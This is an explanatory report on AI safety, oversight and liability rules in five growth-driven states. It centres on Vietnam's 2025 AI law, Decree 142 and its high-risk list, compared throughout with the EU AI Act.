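# Safety, oversight and liability in the AI laws of growth-driven states

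## Growth-driven states and why they regulate AI

Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India and Indonesia differ in wealth, size and political system, but all five governments think the state should help build an artificial intelligence (AI) industry. They are also making rules for AI, which range from an enforceable statute in Vietnam to voluntary guidelines in India. These rules also matter abroad, because a company that faces strict law in one country might move its work to an AI haven, a country whose weaker rules attract AI development or use that other countries would restrict. Whether any of the five could become a haven depends partly on why their governments regulate AI, and an older idea about states and growth is the best starting point for explaining that.

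### The developmental state

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the idea of a growth-driven state its classic form in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a study of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Johnson argued that every state intervenes in its economy, so what matters is how and for what purpose. In the countries that industrialised first, governments had little to do with the new industries and later regulated them through competition rules and consumer protection. In countries that industrialised later, the state led the process itself. American officials worried about the size of companies but had no view on which industries the country ought to have. Japanese officials did, and Johnson called this kind of state developmental, in contrast to the American regulatory state. MITI also had direct power over industry. Until Japan opened up to foreign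 capital in the late 1960s and 1970s, no foreign technology entered the country without the ministry's approval, and its officials pressed patent sellers to lower their royalties.

Alice Amsden, an economist who spent almost ten years studying companies in South Korea and Taiwan, described a harder bargain in The American Prospect (1990). The South Korean government deliberately set prices "wrong". Borrowers on the unofficial market paid real interest of 15 to 20 percent, important customers of the state-controlled banks paid about a quarter of that, and favoured companies in targeted industries got foreign loans at real rates below zero. In return, officials negotiated export targets with business, capped prices on goods from stockings to steel, and punished illegal capital flight with at least ten years in prison. Many governments subsidised industry, but Amsden found Japan, South Korea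 and Taiwan unusual in the discipline they attached to the money. She named India among the places where similar intervention accompanied sputtering growth.

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans explained how officials can work so closely with business without being controlled by it. They need dense personal ties to the companies they steer and a civil service coherent enough to resist those companies, a combination he called "embedded autonomy". *In Search of The 21st Century Developmental State* (2008) describes a test of the civil-service requirement that Evans had run with Jim Rauch. They scored developing countries on how far their main economic agencies hired on merit and offered rewarding long-term careers. A score half a standard deviation higher was associated with 26 percent more GDP between 1970 and 1990, after controls for education and starting income. The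 correlation is large, but it can't settle which came first. Evans also noted that the ties ran to industrial elites and that governments kept the rest of society out, so the people whom an industry might harm had little part in planning it.

### What the five countries share, and what they lack

A developmental state, in the looser sense, is one whose government steers investment towards chosen industries and bases its legitimacy (its accepted right to rule) largely on growth. The five countries fit this definition, but they fit the stricter one, drawn from Japan and South Korea, rather badly.

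These states differ widely in income. The World Bank lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia as high-income economies. Vietnam joined Indonesia in the upper-middle-income group only in July 2026 (World Bank, *Who moves up and why*, 2026), and India is still in the lower-middle-income group. VnEconomy (2026) gives income per head in 2025 as $5,120 for Indonesia, $4,970 for Vietnam and $2,760 for India. The high-income band begins above $14,375 (Fortune, 2026), so the average Saudi or Emirati income is at least five times India's.

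Governments in growth-driven states share a strategy of prioritising AI, funding it publicly and setting a target date. Business Report (2025) attributes the Gulf's AI boom almost entirely to sovereign funds and public policy, with venture capital playing little part. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) likewise credits the UAE's rise to state coordination, long-term planning and sovereign capital. India subsidises access to computing power, and Vietnam has provided for a national AI development fund and vouchers for startups. The target dates often have national significance. India's AI policy serves the goal of *Viksit Bharat* ("developed India") by 2047, and Indonesia's serves *Indonesia Emas* ("golden Indonesia") by 2045, each a hundred years after independence.

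They mostly lack the power to refuse foreign companies. In South Korea the foreign multinational was, in Amsden's words, "a virtual stranger". Vietnam instead grew by attracting factories from multinationals such as Samsung, Apple and Nike, as Guarascio (2026) reported for Reuters. The Gulf states have money to bargain with, but Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, finds that their earlier stakes in Silicon Valley brought home little technology or productive capacity. MITI could make foreign companies accept its terms because they wanted Japan's market more than Japan wanted any one of them. A government whose plan depends on foreign chips, models and investors has a motive to keep its rules light, which bears directly on the fear of havens. But that motive is weak evidence of what a government has done, and some of the five have written stricter laws than it would predict.

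These states also depart from the developmental-state model in their civil services. Evans placed India between the developmental states and predatory ones such as Zaire, because its state sometimes helped industry and sometimes hindered it. The basis of legitimacy also varies. Vietnam, a one-party state, comes closest to the model. Nguyen and Nguyen, who study its digital reforms, connect them with "performance legitimacy", the claim to rule by results. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, calls the Gulf monarchies rentier states, which levy no taxes and hand out welfare from energy revenue in return for rule without political participation. There, AI is meant to replace oil as the source of that revenue. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said, "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data." Governments in India and Indonesia answer to voters, for whom growth is one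 concern among several.

### The growth targets

The UAE's national AI strategy aims for AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in additional growth by 2031, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

Vietnam's figures are the newest, from a strategy that a deputy prime minister approved on 28 August 2026. *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030* (Việt Nam News, 2026) reports that under the strategy the AI economy should equal about 6 percent of GDP by 2030 and AI exports should reach $5 billion a year. The government also expects industries that adopt AI to raise labour productivity by 10 to 15 percent, according to the VietNam Center for Science and Technology Communication's *National AI Strategy* (2026). Article 5 of Vietnam's AI law, in the English text published by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2025), commits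 the state to developing AI as "a key driver for growth". The country's leader, To Lam, has pledged economic growth of at least 10 percent a year for the rest of the decade. The economy grew 8 percent in 2025, and Guarascio cites a World Bank forecast of 6.3 percent for 2026.

Saudi Arabia's national data and AI strategy, launched in 2020, sets targets for inputs: about SAR 75 billion ($20 billion) of investment by 2030 and some 300 new AI ventures. India's most concrete target is for hardware. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government had brought more than 38,000 of a targeted 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, into a subsidised national facility by February 2026. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, estimated in 2025 that AI could add $500 billion to $600 billion to GDP by 2035, but this is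 a forecast rather than a commitment. Indonesia's AI roadmap for 2025 to 2029 is vaguer still. It promises higher productivity but gives no growth figure, according to the OECD's summary, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). The figure cited there, $366 billion of extra GDP by 2030, is an estimate from the consultancy Kearney.

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the five states by ambition. But they show which governments have tied their reputation to an output target that has to be met through AI.

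### Why such a state writes rules at all

Governments trying to build an AI industry have reasons to regulate it, though they might be expected to leave it alone. Johnson's scheme distinguishes growth-driven states like these from states that regulate.

One reason growth-driven states regulate AI is that missing rules can be worse for business than clear ones. The UAE passed a personal data protection law in 2021, but by June 2026 its government had not issued the regulations needed to apply it or clearly named a regulator for private companies. Morgan Lewis describes the result as prolonged uncertainty for business. That month the government announced a single federal authority for AI and data, partly to end such confusion.

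Vietnam's AI law combines safety duties with support for industry, including a fund, vouchers and supervised trials with relaxed rules. Its drafters took the safeguards for high-risk systems from EU and South Korean models and the industry support from an approach like Japan's, according to VietnamPlus, in *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). India's guidelines begin with trust because, officials argue, people will not take up AI at scale without it. But another of the seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", favours innovation when other things are equal.

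These governments probably also regulate AI to protect themselves. A government that justifies its rule by its results has something to lose when a widely used system injures people. None of these motives requires a government to put safety first, and each allows it to take safety seriously until safety measures start to slow investment.

### The legal terms, through one example

Suppose a hospital in Hanoi buys software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The company that trained the software's model is the developer. The provider, which may be the same company, puts the finished product on the market under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the software in its professional work. Vietnam's law follows this chain, and its first article covers research, development, provision and deployment, according to the translation that the government's news portal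 published as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Because a missed infection could kill, lawmakers might well treat the software as a high-risk system. This is a system that a law subjects to stricter duties because it could seriously harm people or the public interest. A typical duty is the conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets the legal requirements before the hospital scans its first patient. The developer may have started from a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base of many systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time.

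How much these rules protect the patient depends on what kind they are. Binding law is law that an authority can enforce with penalties or a person can invoke in court. Soft law, such as an ethics charter or a strategy, cannot be enforced in either way. A framework law is a statute that sets principles and leaves the details to later decrees, so a hospital may have duties that are not yet specified. In a regulatory sandbox, officials might let five hospitals try the software for a year under supervision, with some rules relaxed. A data embassy is a data centre that operates under another country's law, such as one in Riyadh that stores the hospital's scans under Vietnamese law.

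If the software misses an infection even though everybody followed every rule, the patient would probably get nothing under ordinary liability, which usually requires showing that somebody was at fault. No-fault liability would still entitle the patient to compensation.

### The European template

Much of this vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and classifies AI by the harm it could do. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists its four levels as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act bans practices at the unacceptable level, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, so that people know when they are talking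 to a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules. The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products with their own safety legislation has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also added new prohibitions, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS says apply from 2 December 2026.

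Vietnam has borrowed the most from the EU Act. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, describes many of the law's concepts as lifted from the Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU standards to countries outside the Union. Vietnam's law took effect 21 months before the EU's own duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will begin. Okolo and Raji report a standing criticism that poorer countries may import rules that fit neither their economies nor their capacity to enforce them. That criticism is strongest where the copied duties need many trained inspectors, and weaker where a country copies only the categories.

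The five governments have ended up with very different instruments:

| Country | Main instrument | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15) | Yes; a framework law | In force since 1 March 2026, with details left to decrees and a high-risk list that the Prime Minister can update |
| UAE | National AI strategy to 2031 | No; a separate data protection law is binding | Strategy under way; federal authority for AI and data announced on 14 June 2026 |
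| Saudi Arabia | AI Ethics Principles of the national data and AI authority (2023) | No; a separate data protection law is binding | Principles published; a draft law on data centres under foreign law went to consultation in April 2025 |
| India | India AI Governance Guidelines | No; existing laws and 2026 rules on AI-generated content are binding | Guidelines published, with new coordinating bodies recommended |
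| Indonesia | National AI Roadmap 2025–2029 | No; a white paper | Priorities set to 2029; the roadmap was still a white paper in April 2026 |

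## How fast lawmaking shapes the safety rules

Vietnam took about three months to turn a public draft of its AI law into a statute. That pace shaped the safety rules by moving many decisions from the legislature to the Government and leaving outsiders little time to object to the text.

### Vietnam's timeline

In 2025 Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Digital Technology Industry that contained a chapter on AI. The ministry of science and technology then prepared a separate AI law. DFDL's *Vietnam* (2025), a law firm's summary, dates the public draft to September and says the Assembly was due to enact it in the session opening on 20 October. Public comments also closed on 20 October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025).

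Vietnam's draft AI law kept changing while people were commenting on it. Version 5.0 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) is dated 10 October, only four days after version 2.0. An earlier wording reserved at least 30 percent of the seats on a national AI committee for people from outside the state. Version 5.0 kept the committee but dropped the quota, and the final law has no committee.

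*National Assembly approves Vietnam's first AI law* (Hạ, 2025) reported that 429 of the 434 deputies who took part voted for the law on 10 December. The law had 35 articles, down from 56 in the October draft, and took effect on 1 March 2026. The Government signed the main implementing decree, Decree 142, on 30 April, and it applied from the next day. The Prime Minister issued the list of high-risk systems on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August.

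Lawyers disagree about what happened to the older AI chapter. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the earlier AI provisions still apply alongside the new law. But Article 33, in the English text LuatVietnam published as *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), annuls the whole chapter and four other provisions. Baker McKenzie also concludes that the new law replaces the earlier general framework. The Assembly therefore passed and repealed the AI chapter in the same year.

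### What the Assembly left to the Government

Eighteen of the law's 35 articles leave details to the Government, and three more leave matters to the Prime Minister or a minister. The eighteen include six of the seven articles on risk (Articles 9 to 15). Article 9, for example, classes a system as high-risk if it can cause "significant damage", and the Government decides how to apply that test. Article 12 requires companies to report serious incidents but sets no deadline. Decree 142 later set deadlines of 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones. *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (VCI Legal, 2026) counts 46 articles in the decree, 11 more than in the law.

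The law has ten articles on promoting AI (16 to 25) and seven on risk, but this comparison is crude. The promotion articles mostly encourage and prioritise, while the risk articles impose duties, and Article 14, on high-risk systems, is the longest in the law. The Assembly postponed decisions on subsidies as well as safety, and all ten promotion articles leave something to the executive. A startup that waits for its voucher loses money, while a patient may be exposed to an unsafe system until officials decide which systems need checking.

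### Duties that began before the portal opened

From 1 March 2026, providers in Vietnam had to classify each new medium-risk or high-risk system and notify the ministry through an online portal before putting it into service. The Government had not yet published the detailed criteria or the high-risk list, and the portal did not exist. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reported on 5 June that the portal was still not open and that officials had announced no formal alternative. Companies therefore had no official way to comply for at least three months.

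The ministry later launched the portal at its August press briefing, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam targets top three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030*. The portal accepts risk classifications, incident reports and applications for supervised trials.

Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have a 12-month grace period, until 1 March 2027. Those in healthcare, education and finance have 18 months, until 1 September 2027. Authorities can stop a system earlier if it poses a risk of serious damage. The longer period may reflect how hard it is to change software in hospitals and banks, but it also gives more time to healthcare and education, which Article 6 of the same law names as sectors that need stricter management.

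The Prime Minister's list then extended the delay. The statute gave no grace period to systems introduced after 1 March 2026. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), the list gives every listed system in use before 15 August 2026 the same 2027 deadlines, and gives those introduced in the following six months until 1 March 2027. No listed system therefore has to meet the high-risk duties before March 2027, which cuts Vietnam's lead over the EU's postponed duties from 21 months to at most nine for those systems.

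### What changed between the draft and the law

The October draft was stricter than the final law in some respects and more lenient in others:

| Subject | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Law of 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A class of "unacceptable risk" that included social scoring and unlawful mass scraping of faces | No such class; a list of prohibited acts that names neither |
| Explanations | People affected by a high-risk system's decision could ask how it was reached | Public information on how the system works in general |
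| General-purpose models | Extra testing and incident reports for models that pose systemic risk | No separate duties |
| Decisions by the state | No fully automated decisions that directly affect people's rights, unless a sector law allows them | AI does not replace officials' authority, and officials must review its results |
| Insurance for high-risk systems | Compulsory, or an equivalent financial guarantee | Encouraged |
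| Telling the state about a system | Registration compulsory for high-risk systems only | Notification compulsory for medium-risk and high-risk systems |
| Internal and scientific research | Largely exempt | Not exempt |
| Human oversight | No specific ban on disabling it | Disabling or obstructing it is a prohibited act |
| Start of the bans | 12 months after the law takes effect | When the law takes effect |

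The changes to the banned uses matter most in practice. The draft would have banned any system that deliberately manipulated people until they lost their autonomy and suffered physical or mental harm. The final ban covers manipulation only where someone purposefully and systematically fakes or simulates real people or events and causes serious harm. A chatbot that pressures a lonely adult into handing over savings, without pretending to be a real person, would probably have fallen under the draft's ban and may escape the final one. The loss of the ban on face scraping matters less, because the draft prohibited only unlawful scraping and the final law still forbids companies to collect data in breach of data protection law.

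The high-risk list also includes systems that approve or reject applications in ethnic and religious affairs without an official's review. The draft's rule on automated state decisions would have forbidden such systems in most cases. Listing them as high-risk implies that an agency may use them once they pass an assessment. That is hard to reconcile with Article 27 of the law, which requires officials to review AI results.

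If hospital software classed as high-risk missed a patient's tuberculosis, the draft law would have let the patient ask what data the software used and how it reached its result. Under the final law, the patient can instead expect a general description of the product.

### Who asked for the changes

Most of the published comments came from business. At a workshop on 15 October, the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI), the ministry and an Assembly committee heard from companies, lawyers and experts. *Vietnam's AI law* (Song, 2025) reports that the discussion focused on reducing the compliance burden. Dau Anh Tuan of VCCI warned there that "legal rigidity will stifle creativity".

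Some of the changes fit the comments closely. The law firm Lexcomm (2025) objected that the draft did not define "loss of autonomy" or the degree of harm that would trigger the ban on manipulation, and that existing law gave no guidance on social scoring. The final law contains neither the phrase nor the ban on social scoring. Trần, commenting as responsible-AI adviser at the Vietnamese company FPT Software, suggested a transition of 12 to 18 months in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), and the final grace periods are 12 and 18 months. BSA, a software industry association, asked the ministry in *Vietnam* (2025) to concentrate duties on high-risk systems. The final law dropped the separate duties for general-purpose models, which is consistent with that request.

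This evidence is suggestive, but it does not prove that any of these groups caused a change. Lexcomm criticized the bans as unclear, which the drafters could have addressed by adding definitions. When Trần commented, the draft already gave existing high-risk systems 24 months to comply, which is longer than the final period.

Not all businesses wanted weaker rules. Trần asked for explicit duties on developers and criticised the lack of controls on imported AI. According to VCCI (2025), Dau Anh Tuan called strict liability appropriate for high-risk systems, provided the law clarified insurance and set limits on liability.

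Several participants complained about the checks required before launch, but this had little effect on the law. LuatVietnam (2025), a legal publisher with its own AI assistant, wanted looser checks so that products would not be delayed. The law kept the draft's split between high-risk systems that need outside certification and those that providers can assess themselves.

The lobbying continued after the vote. In February 2026, BSA complained in *Vietnam* (2026) about an "extremely short consultation period" on the implementing documents. In May, three weeks after the decree took effect, BSA and other associations asked the Prime Minister not to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk or medium-risk by default.

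### Decrees in the Gulf and AI-assisted drafting in the UAE

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can make law with even less debate. Rulers issue laws by decree after cabinet approval, and the UAE's Federal National Council and Saudi Arabia's Shura Council can advise on them but not block them. A law issued quickly may still be slow to work in practice. The UAE's data protection law went years without implementing regulations, and Vietnam issued the main decree for its AI law two months after the law took effect. For the people a law protects, the wait for these rules matters more than the time taken to adopt the statute.

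The UAE government wants to use AI in lawmaking. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* summarises a white paper the government presented at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The plan is to put all the country's legislation, regulation and case law into one machine-readable system, a "digital twin" of the legal order. It would include the rules of the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own courts. Officials could ask the system which laws apply to a situation and where rules conflict or leave gaps. AI would draft legislation within limits that people set, and people would review the drafts. After a law took effect, the system would track its results against chosen measures, and officials could respond with guidance or adjustments. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office is to lead the work.

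The white paper ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law". Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, nonetheless expects quicker regulatory changes and closer real-time supervision of companies. Whether that would make AI rules safer depends largely on what officials measure. Compliance costs appear within months and are easy to count. Serious accidents may be rare, so a rule that prevents them can seem to bring only costs for years. Finding conflicts between laws is a more promising use, since Vietnam's lawyers could not even agree whether one chapter was still in force.

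### The case for speed and the case against it

An early law gives companies something definite to plan around and can shape products before they spread. Trần cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that about 47,000 Vietnamese companies began using AI in 2024, bringing the total to almost 170,000, or 18 percent of all businesses. Most companies had yet to start, so Trần saw a chance to build in good governance from the beginning. Tran Van Khai, vice-chairman of the Assembly's science committee, called the law urgent.

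Leaving details to the executive also makes the rules easier to revise. The ministry opened consultation on the high-risk list on 9 February 2026 and the Prime Minister adopted it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems enters into force* (2026). If a new kind of system starts to injure people, the Prime Minister can add it to the list without a vote in the Assembly, whereas the EU needed an amending regulation even to move its deadlines.

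But the Prime Minister can also shorten the list, and the government has ambitious growth targets to meet. The executive has already used its discretion to give companies more time by extending the grace period. Short consultations also favour organised groups. BSA could file comments within days, while patients or people refused a loan by an algorithm have no comparable organisation to represent them. Evans noted the same imbalance in the older developmental states.

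Some of the damage from haste is easy to repair. The ministry fixed the missing portal within six months, and officials can rewrite vague criteria by decree. But restoring the right to an explanation or the ban on social scoring would probably take another vote in the Assembly, because a decree fills in the details of a statute and cannot normally add rights or prohibitions that the legislature left out.

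## Risk classes and duties: Vietnam's system step by step

Decree 142 and the Prime Minister's list determine which systems in Vietnam carry the AI law's heaviest duties. Suppose a hospital in Hanoi buys triage software from a foreign company, and the software ranks cases by urgency based on the symptoms someone enters. The list in force since August 2026 does not classify this software as high-risk, even though a patient may die if it ranks a heart attack too low.

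### The three classes

Article 9 of the law, in LuatVietnam's translation, defines a high-risk system as one that can cause significant damage to life, health, rights, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system can confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Every other system is low-risk. The article's criteria for classifying systems are their effect on human rights, safety and security, their sector, and the number of people they reach.

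The medium-risk class concerns deception and is not a milder degree of high risk, so a system that could injure people without deceiving anyone must be either high-risk or low-risk.

Decree 142 then replaced the open test for high risk with a list. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it appears on the Prime Minister's list, as Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column in the newspaper Lao Động. The general criteria guide the officials who write the list, and a company only has to check whether its product is on it. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that only listed systems carry the heavier duties. The classes apply to systems, and a model counts only as a component of one.

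A patient's lawyer could argue that triage software meets Article 9's own wording and that a statute outranks a decree. The argument looks weak, because Article 9 leaves its details to the Government and Article 13 leaves the list to the Prime Minister.

### Where the triage software falls

The class of the triage software depends on who uses it. If patients type their symptoms into a chatbot at home, some could mistake it for a nurse, so the company should probably classify it as medium-risk. The Japanese law firm Atsumi & Sakai calls the test broad and poorly defined in *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and suggests looking for features such as impersonation or direct contact with users. A company could still argue that a clearly labelled chatbot confuses nobody and is therefore low-risk.

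If only the nurses use the software, it is almost certainly low-risk. Under the decree, systems that neither deal directly with the public nor supply it with content are not medium-risk, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. The company then needs no dossier, notification or conformity assessment. Officials check low-risk systems only after an incident or a complaint, or when they see a need to ensure safety.

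The EU's high-risk list, by contrast, names emergency patient triage. Vietnam's list also omits software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. These omissions are odd because Article 6 of the law calls for stricter management of AI in healthcare. The same article lets ministries set detailed requirements for their sectors, so the health ministry could still regulate such software, and ordinary rules on medical devices may also apply. But a patient harmed by the triage software cannot use the AI law's no-fault compensation rule, which covers only high-risk systems.

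Suppose the same hospital also uses a robot that treats patients on a doctor's orders and adjusts its own settings without staff confirming each change. That robot is on the list, so the stricter duties apply to it.

### The list of 46 systems

The text of the list, in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covers six sectors:

| Sector | Systems | Examples | Systems that need outside certification |
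|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Driverless vehicles, traffic signals, aircraft separation, boarding gates | 0 |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Scoring applications for benefits, stopping payments on suspicion of fraud | 4 |
| Education | 3 | Automatic grading, monitoring of pupils' faces and gaze | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots, treatment robots | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | Large transactions and loans that no employee approves | 0 |
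| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases | 1 |

Twenty-five of the 46 entries concern aircraft or airports. Vietnam classifies software that assigns boarding gates without staff approval as high-risk, but not software that decides how long patients wait. The imbalance probably reflects which ministries submitted long lists, because nothing in Article 9 would produce it.

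Vietnam's high-risk list omits software for choosing job applicants and for assessing asylum or visa applications. It covers policing only in part, through systems that detect violations or identify people at transport hubs and major public infrastructure. The EU Act treats many uses in all these fields as high-risk. Vietnam's list includes welfare decisions only where they concern the country's policies for ethnic minorities.

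Some entries on Vietnam's list cover practices that the EU bans. EU law generally prohibits AI that infers pupils' emotions in school, while Vietnam's list includes systems that analyse learners' emotional data, and providers may assess these systems themselves. EU law also prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race or religion. Vietnam's list includes systems that infer ethnicity or belief so that officials can apply administrative measures, though these systems need outside certification.

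Roughly 30 of the 46 entries apply only if the system acts without a person's approval. A credit system, for example, is listed only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the State Bank. A bank can therefore leave the list by having an officer approve each decision. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved, which helps when the officer has time to read the file, but an officer with 200 applications a day may simply accept the software's answer. The word "independent" in the credit entry gives regulators some basis for objecting to approvals given without real review, although many entries mention only approval or confirmation. The EU Act covers software that scores people's creditworthiness whether or not an employee signs the decision.

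### The dossier and the notification

Before launching a medium-risk or high-risk system, the provider prepares a dossier describing the system's purpose, the setting in which it will operate, the people it affects, its main input data and its risk controls. Tilleke & Gibbins notes that providers generally do not have to include source code, model parameters or raw training data, and that equivalent international documentation is acceptable. A foreign robot maker can therefore reuse much of what it wrote for other markets.

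When the provider notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology, the portal automatically issues an identification code and an electronic confirmation without an official first reviewing the file. Hospital managers might easily mistake the code for an approval.

The hospital may rely on the company's classification, but it has to work with the company to reclassify the system if a change creates new or higher risks. If the hospital turned its nurses' triage software into a phone app for patients, for example, the software would probably become medium-risk. Providers must also review the classification after a serious incident reveals a higher risk.

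For medium-risk systems, this procedure is more demanding than the EU's. A European company with a customer-service chatbot has to tell users they are talking to a machine but does not have to notify a ministry. The two regimes are closer for high-risk systems, since the EU requires providers to register systems for most of its listed high-risk uses in a database.

### Conformity assessment

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use and again after any significant change. Where the list calls for certification, a registered or recognised outside body must do the assessment. Otherwise the provider may assess the system itself or hire such a body.

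Only six of the 46 systems need outside certification, and the hospital's treatment robot is one of them. A robot that assists in surgery does not need it, even though its mistakes could be just as serious. Every transport system qualifies for self-assessment, including driverless vehicles and software that keeps aircraft apart. Sector law can add its own checks, and the list leaves out some older aircraft equipment that already has type certification. Vietnam took its reliance on self-assessment largely from the EU Act, which requires outside assessment for few of the stand-alone uses on its list.

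In either case, the provider compiles technical documentation, checks the system against Article 14's requirements and publishes the result on the portal. Monitoring continues after launch. VCI Legal warned in May 2026 that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to certify AI systems. If that remains unresolved, the robot's maker could be unable to get its product certified even if it is willing to comply.

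Under the 2027 deadlines, a hospital treatment robot already in use when the list took effect can run uncertified for six months longer than one that arrives in November 2026.

A foreign provider of any high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, the provider also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. EU law requires a representative from every non-EU provider of a high-risk system, so Vietnam's duty is lighter for most systems on its high-risk list. The foreign triage company needs neither a contact point nor a representative. If its software fails, the hospital may be the only party that Vietnamese officials can easily reach.

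### Logs and human oversight

The hospital and the robot's maker share the duties once treatment starts. Article 15 of the decree requires the maker to run a risk management system (Nam Dương, *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*). The maker must identify dangers to safety and rights, keep its training and test data suitable and representative, and build in ways for people to monitor the robot and intervene. If it tested the robot only on patients much larger than those in Hanoi, these duties should lead it to test again.

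The hospital must use the robot only for its stated purpose and within its limits, and must watch for faults. Staff must also be able to step in. This is consistent with the robot's place on the list, because a robot can act without confirmation each time and still have a stop button that a nurse can press.

The maker must keep operation logs and technical documents to the extent needed for assessment and later inspection. The statute sets no minimum retention period for the logs, whereas the EU Act generally requires six months. If the maker keeps them only briefly, the logs could be gone by the time a patient's injury appears a year after treatment.

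If the hospital is public, Article 27 may add a duty that does not depend on the list. State agencies must write an impact assessment for high-risk systems and for others that significantly affect human rights, social justice or public interests. A public hospital's triage software could plausibly meet that test. The agency is responsible for its assessment and must publish it, except for state secrets, trade secrets and personal data. The EU Act requires a similar assessment from public bodies, but only for high-risk uses.

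### Reporting a serious incident

The duty to report serious incidents covers all AI systems, including the triage software. Suppose the software ranks a woman with a heart attack as non-urgent and she dies in the waiting room. Under the decree, a death is a serious incident. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours if the case is urgent or the system is out of control, and within five working days otherwise. One death might fall under either deadline, but if the software is still ranking other patients the same way, the hospital should treat the case as urgent. A follow-up report on the remedy is due within 15 days of the preliminary one.

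The reporting period starts when the company or hospital confirms the incident. According to Viet An Law, they must confirm it as soon as they have enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation, and a report does not count as an admission of fault. Without these rules, a hospital that feared a lawsuit might keep investigating to postpone the deadline.

Lawyers disagree about who must report incidents. Tilleke & Gibbins says both providers and deployers must. Atsumi & Sakai and Viet An Law read the decree as requiring deployers to report only when nobody can reach the provider. Article 12 of the statute separately requires deployers to record incidents and promptly give notice of them. A cautious deployer, such as a hospital, would report anyway, especially if its provider is abroad.

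The statute also covers events likely to cause significant damage, such as a dangerous ranking that a nurse corrects in time. Viet An Law's summary of the decree mentions only events that have caused harm. If officials follow the narrower wording, they will not receive reports of near misses, which could reveal a fault before it kills someone.

MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that the Government eased the incident-reporting deadlines in the final decree. They are still tighter than most of the EU's. EU providers generally have 15 days to report, but ten after a death and two after a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU duty also centres on high-risk systems. After receiving a report, Vietnamese authorities can ask for the system to be suspended, recalled or reassessed.

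### Prohibited acts

Article 7 applies to every risk class. Besides the narrowed ban on manipulation, it forbids exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, elderly people, people with disabilities, ethnic minorities or people with cognitive difficulties to harm them or others. This ban closely resembles the EU's, which refers to people's social or economic situation instead of naming ethnic minorities.

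Article 7 also prohibits fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. The EU Act has no such ban. Vietnam's is broad enough that officials could use it to stop a fabricated video of a disaster, but also to punish political satire, depending largely on how they interpret "social order" in a one-party state.

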